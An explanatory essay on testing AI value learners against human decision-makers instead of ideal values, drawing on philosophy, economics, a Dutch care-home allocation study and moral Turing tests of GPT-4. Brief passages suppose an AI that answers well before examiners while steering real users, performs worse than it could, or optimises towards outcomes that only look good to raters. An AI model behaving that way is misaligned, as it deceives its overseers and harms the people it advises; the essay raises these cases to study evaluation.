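# Judging value learners against human decision-makers instead of an ideal

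## What is a value learner, and why judge it by comparison?

A value learner is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that infers what people want from evidence such as their choices, words or ratings, and then acts or advises accordingly. Researchers build such systems because people find it very hard to write down in advance everything they care about. The usual way to test a value learner is to measure how far the values it learned are from the person's true values, meaning a single correct set that exists before anyone tries to learn it. Another way is to check whether it does at least as well as a real alternative, such as the officials who make the same decisions today. This comparison is attractive if true values don't exist or if nobody can find out what they are.

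### Learning what someone wants

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives an everyday example. A film service tries to work out what a subscriber likes from the films she picks. She may still be finding out herself, and may try several genres before she settles on thrillers. If the service treats every pick as a considered choice, it will conclude from the two musicals she once sat through that she loves musicals.

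The standard technique for this task is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which gives each action in each situation a numerical score, and the program learns behaviour that scores well. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from behaviour to the reward function behind it. Chatbot developers do something similar when they ask people which of two answers is better and fit a reward function to their choices. The broader task is called the "value learning problem", which *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits to the researcher Nate Soares.

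In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) criticise the common view of success, which is that a system aligned with one person should act to satisfy that person's preferences as fully as possible. To measure success in this sense, Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume a ground-truth reward function, R*, which the subscriber is gradually learning to maximise. The service sees only her actions and produces a series of estimates of R*. The most lenient score measures whether the best action according to each estimate also does well according to R*. Stricter scores compare all the values in each estimate with those in R*, so the service must also learn how much she prefers one film to another.

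How well the service can do depends on the score. Suppose the subscriber's average shortfall from her best option shrinks towards zero over time. The service can then do well on the lenient score by recommending whatever she picked last. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a shrinking average error on the strict scores, because her picks may show which option is best without showing by how much.

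Both scores are ideal standards because they measure distance from the best possible values or outcome. Both definitions use R*, which a mathematician can stipulate in a proof but somebody would have to find for a real subscriber.

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, published between 2016 and 2024. They judged that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 90% nevertheless treated values as measurable. The annotators agreed only about three-quarters of the time on whether a paper defined values. The sample also leans towards learning from human feedback, because every paper in it cites one of four well-known works on that approach.

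### Why behaviour cannot settle the matter

A learner cannot infer R* from human behavior without further assumptions, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions and includes her good sense as well as her biases and mistakes. Together, p and R produce her policy π, which describes what she does in every situation, so that p(R) = π. The learner has to infer both p and R from π.

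Armstrong and Mindermann then assume the best case for the learner, that it already knows π perfectly. It still learns nothing about R, because for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. The planner that outputs π no matter which reward function it receives is enough to prove this.

A scientist who faces too many explanations normally prefers the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann test this remedy, measuring an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. The remedy fails, and the clearest reason is that any pair (p, R) that fits the behaviour has a reversed counterpart. In the counterpart, the reward function is reversed, so that she dislikes everything she liked before, and the planner is reversed, so that it pursues the opposite of whatever reward function it receives. The two reversals cancel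 out, so the new pair fits the same behaviour.

Suppose the film subscriber chooses a thriller over a documentary every night except Friday, when she chooses the documentary. Two opposite explanations fit her choices equally well.

| | What she wants | How she chooses | Saturday to Thursday | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account A | Thrillers | Well, except on Fridays | Thriller | Documentary (her one mistake) |
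| Account B | Documentaries | Badly, except on Fridays | Thriller (a mistake each night) | Documentary |

A service that relies on account A will offer thrillers all week, while one that relies on account B will offer documentaries and, if A is true, be wrong every night. More viewing data cannot show which account is true, because both always predict the same viewing. Preferring the simpler account doesn't help much either, because B is only a couple of minus signs longer than A.

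Other unwelcome accounts are even simpler. In one, the subscriber wants nothing and just behaves as she does. In another, she wants whatever she happens to do at each moment, so she never makes a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann show that such accounts are close to the minimum possible length. They argue, less formally, that an account people would find reasonable must be longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. Their measure of simplicity depends on the programming language. The results hold for languages in which operations such as negation are short to write, but one could contrive a language in which they fail.

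People still judge what others want and when they are mistaken, and their judgments often agree. Nobody who knew the subscriber would take account B seriously. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions that observation alone does not supply. These "normative assumptions" are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. A value learner needs some of them too, and its designers have to build them in. Value learning therefore remains possible despite the result. The result also doesn't settle whether true values exist, and Armstrong and Mindermann themselves write of a "true decomposition" that the learner fails to pick out.

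### Steiner's case against true values

Charlie Steiner's *Reducing Goodhart*, a series of five posts on the AI Alignment Forum, goes a step further and drops the true decomposition. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once someone optimises for the measure. For instance, trainers who reward dolphins for each piece of litter they bring in teach them to tear the litter into smaller pieces. The law seems to be a problem for value learners, because the values they learn are a proxy for true values. A powerful system that optimises even a very good proxy will probably push the world into states where the learned values no longer match the true ones.

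Steiner objects to the assumption that people have true values from which a proxy can diverge. In the closing post, *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner argues roughly that people are physical systems with no fixed set of preferences inside them. To infer preferences from such a system, an observer must first choose a model of the person and their environment. Different choices give different preferences, and even complete knowledge of someone's brain might not narrow the models down to one. On Steiner's view, several models can all be acceptable descriptions of the same person, so they need not be rival guesses about a hidden fact. One can therefore compare inferred values only with other inferred values.

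Suppose the film subscriber tells her friends she would like to watch more documentaries, but keeps watching thrillers. Her viewing may show what she wants, with the remark being a polite aspiration, or the remark may show what she wants, with the viewing being weakness after a long day. She might well accept either reading as a fair description of herself. If so, both are admissible models of values, meaning readings that fit the evidence and that the person would accept. Account B in the table also fits the evidence, but it is not admissible because she would laugh at it. Steiner likewise wants the choice of model to come from learning how people wish to be modelled. This is circular, as Steiner openly accepts, because the system has to infer those wishes too.

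A fair reply is that the difficulty of finding the right model does not prove that no model is right. Perhaps exactly one reading of the subscriber is correct and nobody can identify it. This matters for design. If one reading is correct, a learner can assign each a probability and average over them, but if none is uniquely correct, those probabilities don't refer to anything. Steiner mostly responds by challenging anyone with a favourite method for detecting true values to explain how it models people, say why that way is good, and compare it with reasonable alternatives. This shifts the burden of proof without settling the question. The disagreement makes little difference to someone testing a value learner, though, because the tester doesn't have R* in either case.

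### Five choices that define a comparative standard

A value learner meets a comparative standard if it does at least as well as a named real alternative. This standard compares results, using the admissible models of values to score them, whereas Steiner compares one body of inferred values with another. It needs no ideal outcome, provided that someone can rank two options without knowing the best one.

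"At least as well" is too vague to test until somebody makes five choices:

- the comparator, which is the alternative the learner is measured against;
- the range of decisions over which the comparison runs;
- the measure, which scores each result;
- the way results are combined, either on average or case by case;
- the margin, which is how much better than the comparator, or how little worse, the learner must be to pass.

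Let m(L, d) be the score of the learner's result in decision d, m(C, d) the comparator's score, and δ the margin. To pass a test on average, the learner needs the mean of m(L, d) − m(C, d) over the whole range of decisions to be at least δ. To pass case by case, it needs this difference to be at least δ in every decision. The learner must do better than the comparator if δ is positive, but can do slightly worse if δ is negative.

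Three comparators come up most often, and proposed standards differ largely in which one they use. The first is existing decision-makers and institutions, with their current rules and habits. The second is unaided choice, meaning what a person would choose without the learner's help. The third is the status quo trajectory, meaning how things would go over time if nobody deployed the learner.

### Allocating places in a care home

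A Dutch study of nursing-home waiting lists shows the five choices in a real setting. *Reduced Waiting Times by Preference-Based Allocation of Patients to Nursing Homes* (Arntzen, Bekker and colleagues, 2022) simulated a program that assigns older people to homes so as to maximise the total "willingness" of everyone placed. The program learns very little, because people state their preferences on a form, but a more ambitious value learner doing the same job would face the same test. Ten care organisations around Amsterdam are now putting the model into practice, according to Amsterdam Science Park's *Mathematical model reduces waiting times in elderly care*.

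Arntzen and colleagues used current practice as their comparison. Each person applies to one home, and each home keeps its own list. Someone who has waited six months and whose condition has worsened gets the first free bed in an acceptable area. *How access to long-term care affects short-term care* describes how, without a central register, regional staff have to contact homes one at a time to ask about beds. In Norway the comparison would be closer to a person's judgment. Officials there weigh resources, severity of need and likely benefit, and *Needs assessment in long-term care* reports that these principles conflict.

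The other two comparators, unaided choice and the status quo trajectory, would change the question. The Dutch form shows applicants the expected wait for each choice so that they can reconsider. Unaided choice would be the home they would have named without seeing the waits. The status quo trajectory would include the ageing of the population, which Arntzen and colleagues expect to make waiting worse. A program that held waits at today's level might then beat the trajectory but only match current practice.

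The decisions were about where to place people who need long-term somatic (physical) care in two regions, Rotterdam and rural Twente. Success there would not be evidence of success at the earlier decision of who qualifies for care. Australia uses an automated tool in its aged-care assessments, and in October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the responsible department had administered the system unreasonably. Human assessors cannot change the tool's results even when they judge them clinically inappropriate, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

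Arntzen and colleagues measured five outcomes. Two were the wait for any bed and the wait for a bed in a preferred home. The other three recorded whether people were living at home, in a temporary placement or in a preferred home when they left the system, for instance by dying. Designers have a good deal of freedom in choosing what to measure. *Approaches to the Algorithmic Allocation of Public Resources* (2023), a review of such systems, found that comparisons with the status quo usually measure the same goal the system optimises. Among studies that gave figures, waiting times improved by 49% on average. A system will tend to look good when judged by the goal it was built to optimise, but the people it serves may care about something else.

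The program did well on average, but its results varied between groups. In Rotterdam, the mean wait for any bed fell from 166 days to 80, and the share of people who ended up in a preferred home rose from 33.5% to 49.3%. People who asked for a fast placement and named one preferred home got a bed within about a day, but only 19.2% of them ended up in that home, compared with 33.5% of everyone under current practice. People who chose to wait for one preferred home waited 179 days for a bed, which is 13 days longer than the current average for any bed but shorter than the current average of 544 days for a preferred home.

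These results still compare a group with a whole population. A strict case-by-case test would need each person's result under both systems. It would also require deciding whether a longer wait counts as a loss when the person asked for it.

Arntzen and colleagues set no margin in advance. They reported only differences whose 95% confidence intervals did not overlap, which guards against chance results but doesn't establish how large a gain is worth having. A region that has to pay for a new placement office and a shared database might reasonably demand an average saving of 30 days, and the Rotterdam result would easily meet that. If the region instead required that no group wait longer for a bed than people do now on average, the extra 13 days, taken at face value, would be too long, though they would be acceptable if the region allowed up to two extra weeks.

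## Can one choice be called better without knowing which is best?

A comparative standard works only if somebody can rank two results without knowing the best possible one. People do this all the time in simple cases. They can tell that a shorter wait for a nursing-home bed is better than a longer one without knowing the shortest achievable wait. Economists and philosophers have long argued over whether the same holds for harder comparisons, such as those between institutions or whole societies. Their arguments also apply to value learners, which face the added difficulty that one person's values may support several rankings.

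### Comparing real alternatives

In a 1969 article, *Information and Efficiency* (quoted at length in Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint*, 2021), the economist Harold Demsetz attacked what he called the "nirvana approach", in which an economist compares an existing institution with an ideal one, finds a gap, and concludes that the institution is inefficient. According to Econlib's *Harold Demsetz*, he accused the economist Kenneth Arrow of reasoning this way. Demsetz preferred a "comparative institution approach", in which the economist compares arrangements that could really exist and picks the one that copes best with the problem.

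For example, an unregulated market produces too much pollution, and in an economic model a tax corrects this. But as Conversable Economist points out, real legislators would have to pass the tax and real regulators would have to run it, and both have their own interests. To judge whether the tax would improve matters, one has to compare the existing market with the tax as it would turn out in practice, rather than with the ideal.

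Demsetz thought the nirvana approach encouraged three fallacies. Roughly, people assume that an alternative must be better because the present arrangement has faults ("the grass is always greener"), that the change will cost nothing ("the free lunch"), or that everyone will behave better afterwards ("the people could be different"). The first is easy to commit with value learners. Evidence that care-home officials misjudge applicants does not show that a program would judge them better. Equally, a program's mistakes are no reason to reject it until someone has checked how many the officials make.

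The comparative approach is hard to follow in practice. Cole (2013), in *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, notes that Demsetz claimed to compare institutions in his own 1967 paper on property rights but analysed only one. Demsetz also allowed economists to use an ideal as a standard, as long as they measured every practical alternative against it. A tester who doesn't know a person's true values has no such standard and needs another way to decide which of two results is better.

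### Ranking without an ideal

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued that we can judge one choice better than another without knowing which is best. In *The Idea of Justice*, a lecture that previewed his 2009 book of the same title, Sen (2008) argued that asking what a perfectly just society would be like is the wrong place to start if the aim is to make the world less unjust. Many political philosophers, most famously John Rawls, start with that question.

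Sen gives the example of someone choosing between a Picasso and a Dalí, who doesn't have to identify the perfect picture first. Knowing which option is best may not even help in comparing two others. Knowing that Everest is the highest mountain in the world, for instance, doesn't help anyone work out whether Kilimanjaro is higher than Mount McKinley. Similarly, eighteenth-century campaigners could judge that abolishing slavery would make society more just without first ending its other injustices or describing a perfect society. In a passage from the book quoted in a La Vie des idées review, Sen also denies any "analytical connection" between comparing two alternatives and first identifying a supreme one.

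Sen argues that even someone who knows the ideal can't compare other options just by measuring how far each falls short of it. Options fall short in different respects, and a description of the ideal doesn't specify how to weigh them. Closeness to the ideal can even be misleading. Suppose a married couple's ideal is for both of them to move into a care home by the river, but it has only one free bed. One plan puts the husband there and his wife in a home across town. Another puts both of them in a third home. The first plan matches half of the ideal and the second none of it, but the couple would much prefer the second because they would live together.

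Crooked Timber's *Amartya Sen’s Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010) objects that reformers need a theory of perfect justice because they have to do more than compare two societies. They also have to weigh principles of justice against each other and decide whether one generation may suffer so that later ones can live in a more just society.

Calling one society "more just" than another means little until someone decides what matters and how much. Anyone who can identify the ideal society must already have a way of scoring societies, and can apply it directly to two imperfect ones, so the ideal adds nothing to the comparison.

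Sen concedes that a series of improvements need not end at the best option, and his critics have used this against him. A ranking of a finite set guarantees a best option only if it covers every pair of options and is transitive, meaning that if x is better than y and y is better than z, then x is better than z. Sen accepts less than this, because a ranking that leaves some pairs uncompared can still settle many practical questions.

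### Climbing the wrong hill

In his 2010 article *Ideal and Nonideal Theory*, the philosopher A. John Simmons used the mountain analogy to argue against Sen. Height stands for justice, and nearby points on the map stand for similar societies. Carroll (2016), in *The False Promise of Ideal Guidance on the Target View*, calls the two possible landscapes Mount Fuji and Mount Everest. A climber who only goes up will reach the top of Fuji, which has a single peak, but may end on one of the lesser peaks around Everest. Simmons thinks justice is like Everest, so reformers need a long-term target because local improvements can lead them away from it.

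A value learner could get stuck in the same way. For example, a film service might recommend thrillers that suit a subscriber slightly better than the ones she would choose herself. Its picks would be better than hers every evening, but she would never discover the documentaries she would have come to love.

The political philosopher Gerald Gaus (2018) explains where the lesser peaks come from using a model from evolutionary biology, in which a system has N parts and each part interacts with K others. If K is zero, improving each part separately leads to the best combination. As K rises, a change that helps in one combination may do harm in another, and more peaks appear.

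Gaus imagines a society that has to organise public goods, private goods, incomes and employment, each through markets, bureaucracy or democratic votes. That makes 81 possible societies. At present, a bureaucracy supplies public goods and markets handle everything else. Someone whose ideal society leaves only private goods to the market scores that ideal 100 for justice and the present society 50. Putting public goods to the vote would bring society closer to the ideal, but the rich might then dominate the voting, which would lower the score to 40. Letting officials distribute incomes would raise the score to 60 but take society further from the ideal. Gaus calls this dilemma "The Choice" and argues that it becomes almost certain as N and K increase.

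Those scores are only illustrative. To estimate how much value each strategy loses, Hankins, Muldoon and Wiens simulated both in *Pursuing social progress* (2026), using grids of 33 by 33 squares. Each square stood for a possible society with a fixed value, and each grid had between one and 19 peaks. One group of agents always moved to the best neighbouring square and stopped when no neighbour was better. The other group knew where the highest peak was. Its members looked at the three neighbouring squares closest to that peak and moved to the best of them. In a second experiment, Hankins and colleagues removed between 3% and 39% of the squares to represent societies that nobody could bring about.

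| | Step-by-step improvers | Agents aiming at the ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the ideal, no squares removed | 35% | 100% |
| Average final value, as a share of the ideal | 73% | 100% |
| Steps that made things worse | None | 17% |
| Reached the ideal, some squares removed | 31% | 67% |
| Ended worse off than they began, some squares removed | None | 6% |

Agents who improve step by step can get stuck short of the ideal. The average of 73% includes the improvers who reached it, so those who got stuck must have averaged only about 58%. Aiming at the ideal also has drawbacks, because if each step takes a generation, about one generation in six deliberately makes things worse. And when roughly a third of the squares were missing, only 39% of the agents who aimed at the ideal reached it.

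Hankins and colleagues acknowledge that they are very generous to those agents in their first experiment by letting them know exactly where the ideal lies. Gaus doubts that real reformers could know this. The interactions that create lesser peaks also make unfamiliar societies hard to predict. People can estimate the effect of one change to their own society, but they know little about a society several changes away, and the ideal is usually further off still. Gaus expects that reformers who got close to the ideal would revise their view of it, and so would have made sacrifices for a goal they no longer held. According to Niskanen Center's *Political Idealism Leads Us Astray*, Gaus concludes that Sen is more right than wrong.

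Another reply in Sen's defense is that Simmons's objection is about how to plan a long journey, whereas Sen's claim is about whether one option is better than another. A society that scores 60 is better than one that scores 50, even if the higher-scoring society turns out to be a dead end. If dead ends matter, one can compare whole courses of action instead of single steps. Over a year of viewing, a film service that occasionally tries a documentary may do better than one that never does, and a tester can find this out without knowing the subscriber's ideal film. The risk of getting stuck remains, because nobody can compare courses of action further ahead than they can predict. A tester who makes such comparisons should therefore think carefully about how long a period they cover.

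### Better by whose values?

Kilimanjaro and Mount McKinley are easy to compare because each has a definite height and everyone measures height in the same way. The simulated agents likewise all agree on the value of every square. A value learner has no such agreed measure if several models of a person's values are admissible and there may be no true values to decide between them. Sen (1999) places a similar problem at the centre of social choice theory, that of reaching one judgment about a society whose members have different preferences and concerns, but here the differences are between models of a single person's values.

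The most cautious solution is the unanimity rule, under which one option is better than another if and only if every admissible model of values gives it a higher score. This standard is hard to meet, but some algorithms guarantee improvement under every weighting of a fixed list of values.

Suppose a widow is applying to care homes. She is close to her daughter, has fallen twice at home, and likes to cook for herself and get up when she pleases. Three models of her values are admissible. The family model gives most weight to seeing her daughter, the safety model to moving soon, and the independence model to keeping her own routines. Without help, she would apply to Elm House, which is near her daughter but has a long waiting list. The learner considers two other plans. Oak House is even nearer to her daughter, has a shorter wait and gives each resident a small kitchen. Ash House has a fairly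 short wait and the best kitchens but is an hour's drive away.

| | Family model | Safety model | Independence model | Compared with her own choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elm House (her own choice) | 7 | 3 | 5 | |
| Oak House | 8 | 6 | 7 | Better |
| Ash House | 3 | 5 | 8 | No verdict |

All three models score Oak House above Elm House, so the learner's plan is better than her own choice, whichever model one prefers. Ash House does better than Elm House on safety and independence but much worse on family, so the models rank the two differently and the unanimity rule doesn't place either above the other.

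Adding up the scores to compare the houses requires deciding how much each model counts, and the widow's behaviour may not be enough to determine that. The units are arbitrary, because doubling all of a model's scores leaves its ranking unchanged. The current totals favour Ash House by 16 to 15, but if the family model's scores were doubled, Elm House would win by 22 to 19.

The lack of a verdict doesn't mean the two homes are equally good. If they were, any small improvement to Ash House would make it better than Elm House. Suppose Ash House redecorates and its score rises by half a point in every model. It still scores well below Elm House in the family model, so there is still no verdict.

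The learner could tell the widow about Ash House and ask how much she would mind seeing less of her daughter. Her answer might rule out one of the models. Until then, nobody can claim that either the learner's choice or the widow's is better. A tester who counts such cases as failures gives the widow's choice the benefit of the doubt. That may be sensible, but it goes beyond the unanimity rule.

### Why a majority of models is not enough

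Two of the three models prefer Ash House to Elm House, and a tester who wants more verdicts might let the majority decide. Suppose Oak House is full and the learner finds another option, Birch House. It has a bed free next week and is a moderate distance from the daughter, but it has a strict timetable. It scores 5 on the family model, 8 on safety and 3 on independence. Under majority rule, the learner recommends any change that most of the models support.

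| Change of plan | Models in favour | Model against |
|---|---|---|
| From Elm House to Ash House | Safety, independence | Family |
| From Ash House to Birch House | Family, safety | Independence |
| From Birch House to Elm House | Family, independence | Safety |

Each change counts as an improvement by majority, but the third takes the widow back to where she started. If she pays €50 for each change, she ends up with the same home and €150 less, which is a loss under every model. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same pattern in elections in the eighteenth century. If developers test each new version of a learner against the previous one, every version could pass by majority without the latest being any better than the first.

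Requiring a larger majority only makes the cycle longer. With ten options and ten models, the rankings can form a cycle in which each step, including the last one back to the start, has the support of nine models. Majorities also depend on how the models are counted. If a designer splits the family model into one about the widow's daughter and another about her grandchildren, and both prefer Elm House, the two-to-one majority for Ash House becomes a tie, even though nothing about the widow has changed.

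Unanimity avoids both problems. Copying a model does not change whether all the models agree. Cycles cannot occur either, provided each model's ranking is transitive. If every model ranks y above x and z above y, then every model also ranks z above x, so a series of unanimous improvements can never return to its starting point.

### How much the ranking covers

In exchange, the tester must accept a partial ranking, which leaves some pairs of options unranked. The four homes make six pairs, and the unanimity rule ranks only one of them, placing Oak House above Elm House. Admitting another model can remove pairs from the ranking but never add any. Without the independence model, the rule would also place Oak House and Birch House above Ash House. With the family model alone, it would rank all six pairs.

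One bad model can prevent the rule from ever ranking one plan above another. If a tester admitted a model of the widow's values along with its exact reverse, like the reversed account of the film subscriber in section 1, the two would rank every pair of plans in opposite orders. The rule is useful only after somebody has excluded such models.

Some gaps will remain even with a sensible list of models. Sen distinguishes gaps caused by missing information from gaps that remain even with all the facts, because nobody can resolve the conflict between considerations. More conversations with the widow might close the first kind, but not the second if she is truly torn between her daughter and her independence.

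The choice of models therefore strongly affects whether a learner passes. A developer could drop the independence model because it blocks a favourable result, and a critic could look for another plausible model that blocks it. To prevent this, the tester has to settle the list of admissible models before anyone sees the scores.

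## Which comparisons with humans have been proposed as standards?

A tester who has settled the list of admissible models must still choose a comparator and a margin. Several researchers have proposed human comparators for AI systems, though few had value learners specifically in mind. These range from an ordinary person answering moral questions to an outstanding professional at work.

### A Turing test for morality

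In 2000, Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser made one of the earliest proposals, a moral version of the Turing test. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. In the moral version, the conversation would be about morality. Judges would not have to agree on an ethical theory, because they would only have to say which one they thought was the machine.

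Someone can talk well about morality and still behave badly, so Allen and colleagues also considered a version of the test that compared actions. The judge would read a description of something a person did and another of something a machine did, with no details that revealed which was which. But a machine that consistently behaved better than people would fail, because the judge could tell it apart from them.

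Their solution was the comparative moral Turing test. The judge now only has to say whether one of the two acted less morally, not which one is the machine. The machine passes if it is not judged the less moral one. The comparator is a human in the same situation, the measure is the judges' opinion, and the margin is zero, since a tie is enough to pass.

Judges will sometimes disagree, so a tester needs a rule for combining their verdicts. CogSci Summaries, a website that condenses research papers, gives a rule under which the machine passes unless judges pick it as the less moral one "significantly more often than the human". How much worse the machine can do than the human and still pass then depends on the size of the test. Suppose judges must choose one member of each pair, and the tester uses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. With 10 pairs, the machine still passes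 if judges pick it 8 times, because a machine exactly as moral as the humans would be picked at least that often about 5.5% of the time by chance. With 1,000 pairs, it fails once they pick it 527 times. A developer could therefore improve a machine's chance of passing by running a small test. To prevent this, the tester could fix the allowed margin in advance and require enough pairs to show that the machine is within it.

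Allen and colleagues themselves suspected that matching humans was not enough. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm (2015) take up this worry in *Issues in robot ethics*, arguing that people are fallible and easily distracted and that nobody would want a robot that was equally so. They therefore use the comparative test to look for an agent that is "unfailingly more moral" over a set of situations, a much stricter standard than matching humans. They also doubt that any robot could meet this standard everywhere, because designers can only describe a limited range of situations to a machine, and someone will always be able to find a case outside that range in which the robot fails.

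The word "unfailingly" matters because a machine that behaved slightly better than people in 99 cases out of 100 and appallingly in the other would probably pass a test of average behaviour. It would fail a case-by-case test, but that test would still allow bad behaviour whenever the human it was compared with had behaved just as badly.

### GPT-4 takes the test

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, ran a version of both tests on GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. Sixty-eight undergraduates on an introductory philosophy course each explained in a few sentences why ten actions were or were not wrong, such as holding a passer-by at gunpoint to get money for drugs. Raters picked the best student answer for each action, and GPT-4 answered the same questions.

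The judges were 286 American adults, who did not know at first that a machine had written any of the answers. They compared the two answers for each action on ten questions, such as which writer was more virtuous and which answer they agreed with more. They rated GPT-4's answers higher on almost every question, including those about intelligence and trustworthiness. Aharoni and colleagues then told the judges that a computer had written one answer in each pair and asked them to identify it. They did significantly better than chance.

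GPT-4 passed the comparative test but failed the imitation test, much as Allen and colleagues had feared a good machine might. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that people may have identified its answers as a machine's because they seemed better than a person's. They worry that people so impressed by a machine's moral advice may accept harmful advice without question.

The human answers were a fairly weak standard. Raters chose the best ones, but the writers were students on an introductory course who had no particular reason to try hard. GPT-4's answers were also longer, averaging 405 characters against 324, even though the researchers had told it to be brief. Both the students and GPT-4 were commenting on what other people had done. The experiment did not examine how an adviser treats the person being advised, which a care-home applicant might reasonably want to know.

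### Objections to the moral Turing test

Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz argued against the whole approach in 2016. In their view, a test based on imitation is open to deception, can miss poor reasoning, and allows a system to perform worse than it could. A program that helps people choose care homes might give good answers to an examiner and then steer real applicants towards homes with empty beds. It might recommend the right home for a bad reason and get the next case wrong. Or it might only match an overworked official when its designers could have made it far better with a little more effort.

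Arnold and Scheutz propose verification instead. They say designers should build systems whose reasoning people can inspect to tell in advance how the systems will act.

Part of this criticism does not apply to the comparative test, because a machine gains nothing in it by seeming human. But all three failures of the care-home program could still occur under that test. Verification would deal with them better, at least for systems simple enough to inspect, but the inspector needs something to check the reasoning against. If that is a complete list of correct moral answers, the system is again being judged against an ideal. If it is a short list of requirements, such as never hiding a home's drawbacks, someone still has to decide whether a system that meets them is better than the official it would replace.

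*Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots* (Estrada, 2018) defends a different reading of Turing, who asked for "fair play" for machines in a 1947 lecture. Colleagues forgive the blunders a mathematician makes while trying out a new method, but people would probably show a machine no mercy for the same blunders. Estrada concludes that a fair test holds a machine to the standards that people already use for humans at the same task. Nobody asks whether a human adviser who gives sound advice is merely imitating a good adviser, so asking this about a machine holds it to a different standard.

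Estrada allows different standards for humans and machines, as long as people notice that they are using two and can explain why. For example, they may want driverless cars to be safer than human drivers.

People often judge humans and AI systems by different standards. In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) cite studies that found this, and argue that it undermines the assumption that an AI system should do what a human would do in its place. This is a problem for any test that hides whether a human or a machine acted, because hiding it removes prejudice against machines but also removes differences that matter. For example, an official who tells a nervous applicant "My mother was happy at Elm House" may be kind and truthful, but a program that said the same would be lying, since it has no mother. A judge who didn't know which speaker was the program would rate the two statements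 equally.

### "About as good as humans"

In 2023, AI researcher Matthew Barnett started an argument by claiming that GPT-4 was close to human-level moral judgment. He aimed the claim at Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Yudkowsky had once illustrated the danger with a story in which someone asks a genie to get their mother out of a burning building, and the genie throws her out because the wish did not say she should survive.

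Barnett pointed out that GPT-4 usually does what people mean rather than what they literally say, and that it gives reasonable answers to ethical questions. He therefore thought AI was probably on its way to an adequate solution to the "value identification problem", the problem of specifying which outcomes are good and which are bad. By "adequate" he meant "about as good as humans", so an AI meets his standard if it can tell good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as an ordinary person can. (Stuart Armstrong has used "adequate" to describe outcomes rather than judgments.) Barnett relied on GPT-4's general behaviour and did not report a measured comparison with people.

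Barnett distinguished between an AI system understanding what people value, stating it openly so that others can use it, and caring about it. He claimed that GPT-4 understood and stated human values fairly well, but made no claim about whether it cared about them. He also thought that MIRI had expected stating them to be hard.

Yudkowsky denied this and said that the difficulty had always been the third. He had long expected a superintelligent machine to predict what people would approve of, but getting a system to predict human values is different from getting it to adopt them. A successful fraudster likewise needs a very good understanding of what the victim cares about. Barnett answered that he was claiming that a usable statement of human values had arrived earlier and more easily than MIRI had suggested in its writings. He said he had never accused MIRI of thinking that a superintelligence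 would fail to understand people.

Bensinger questioned how useful it would be for a machine to match human judgment about what is good. He argued that people can already get a human-level opinion by phoning a stranger or a moral philosopher, and that nobody thinks this solves much of the problem of making AI safe. A machine that matches people therefore has to offer some further benefit, such as producing a huge number of judgments that people would be too slow to make.

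Another participant thought the phone call was a poor analogy, because a person on the phone lacks the context of a decision and thinks too slowly to advise on every step, whereas a language model could be part of the system that makes the decision. Barnett did not rely on this argument. He accepted that human-level judgment might or might not help with the rest of the problem, and said he was arguing only that one part had turned out easier than expected.

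Soares thought that answers to ethical dilemmas were the wrong thing to measure. Knowing to call an ambulance when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre is easy, but it is hard to find a goal that stays good when a very powerful system pursues it as far as it can. Such a system might find outcomes that look wonderful to the people who rate them but are terrible. Soares did not think that ordinary people could state a safe goal directly, so a machine that matched them would not have one either. He thought that sufficiently careful people could specify one indirectly, by pointing the system at whatever they would conclude after long reflection.

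Barnett asked what specific things people could do that models would not soon be able to do. As an example, Soares said he did not expect the next models, if trained only on text written up to 1990, to propose this kind of indirect approach when asked what superintelligent machines should do. He added that even a success would be only loosely related to the ability he had in mind.

### Whose values count as human?

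Part of the disagreement was about what "human values" means. One participant suggested that Barnett and most of the commenters meant what people say when asked about their values, or what they would do in various situations. MIRI seemed to mean what people would value after much more thought. Yudkowsky calls this "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would want if people knew more, thought more clearly and had grown up further together. A model could learn the first kind of values from existing text, but to work out the second, it would need to come up with new moral ideas, which the participant thought was as hard as making scientific discoveries.

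Barnett agreed that a fully independent superintelligence might need the second kind. But he noted that Yudkowsky had advised against building one at the first attempt and had recommended building AI for limited tasks instead. An AI that looks for a cure for cancer has to know not to kill the patients, but it can leave most other moral questions alone. Barnett considered GPT-4 substantial progress towards that. He saw coherent extrapolated volition as something to hope for if everything else went well, and did not think survival depended on it.

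He also asked whether a highly moral and intelligent person who became almost all-powerful would really destroy the world. One participant thought such a person probably would. A good neighbour is not necessarily a good judge or a good general, and people have had very little practice at ruling everything well.

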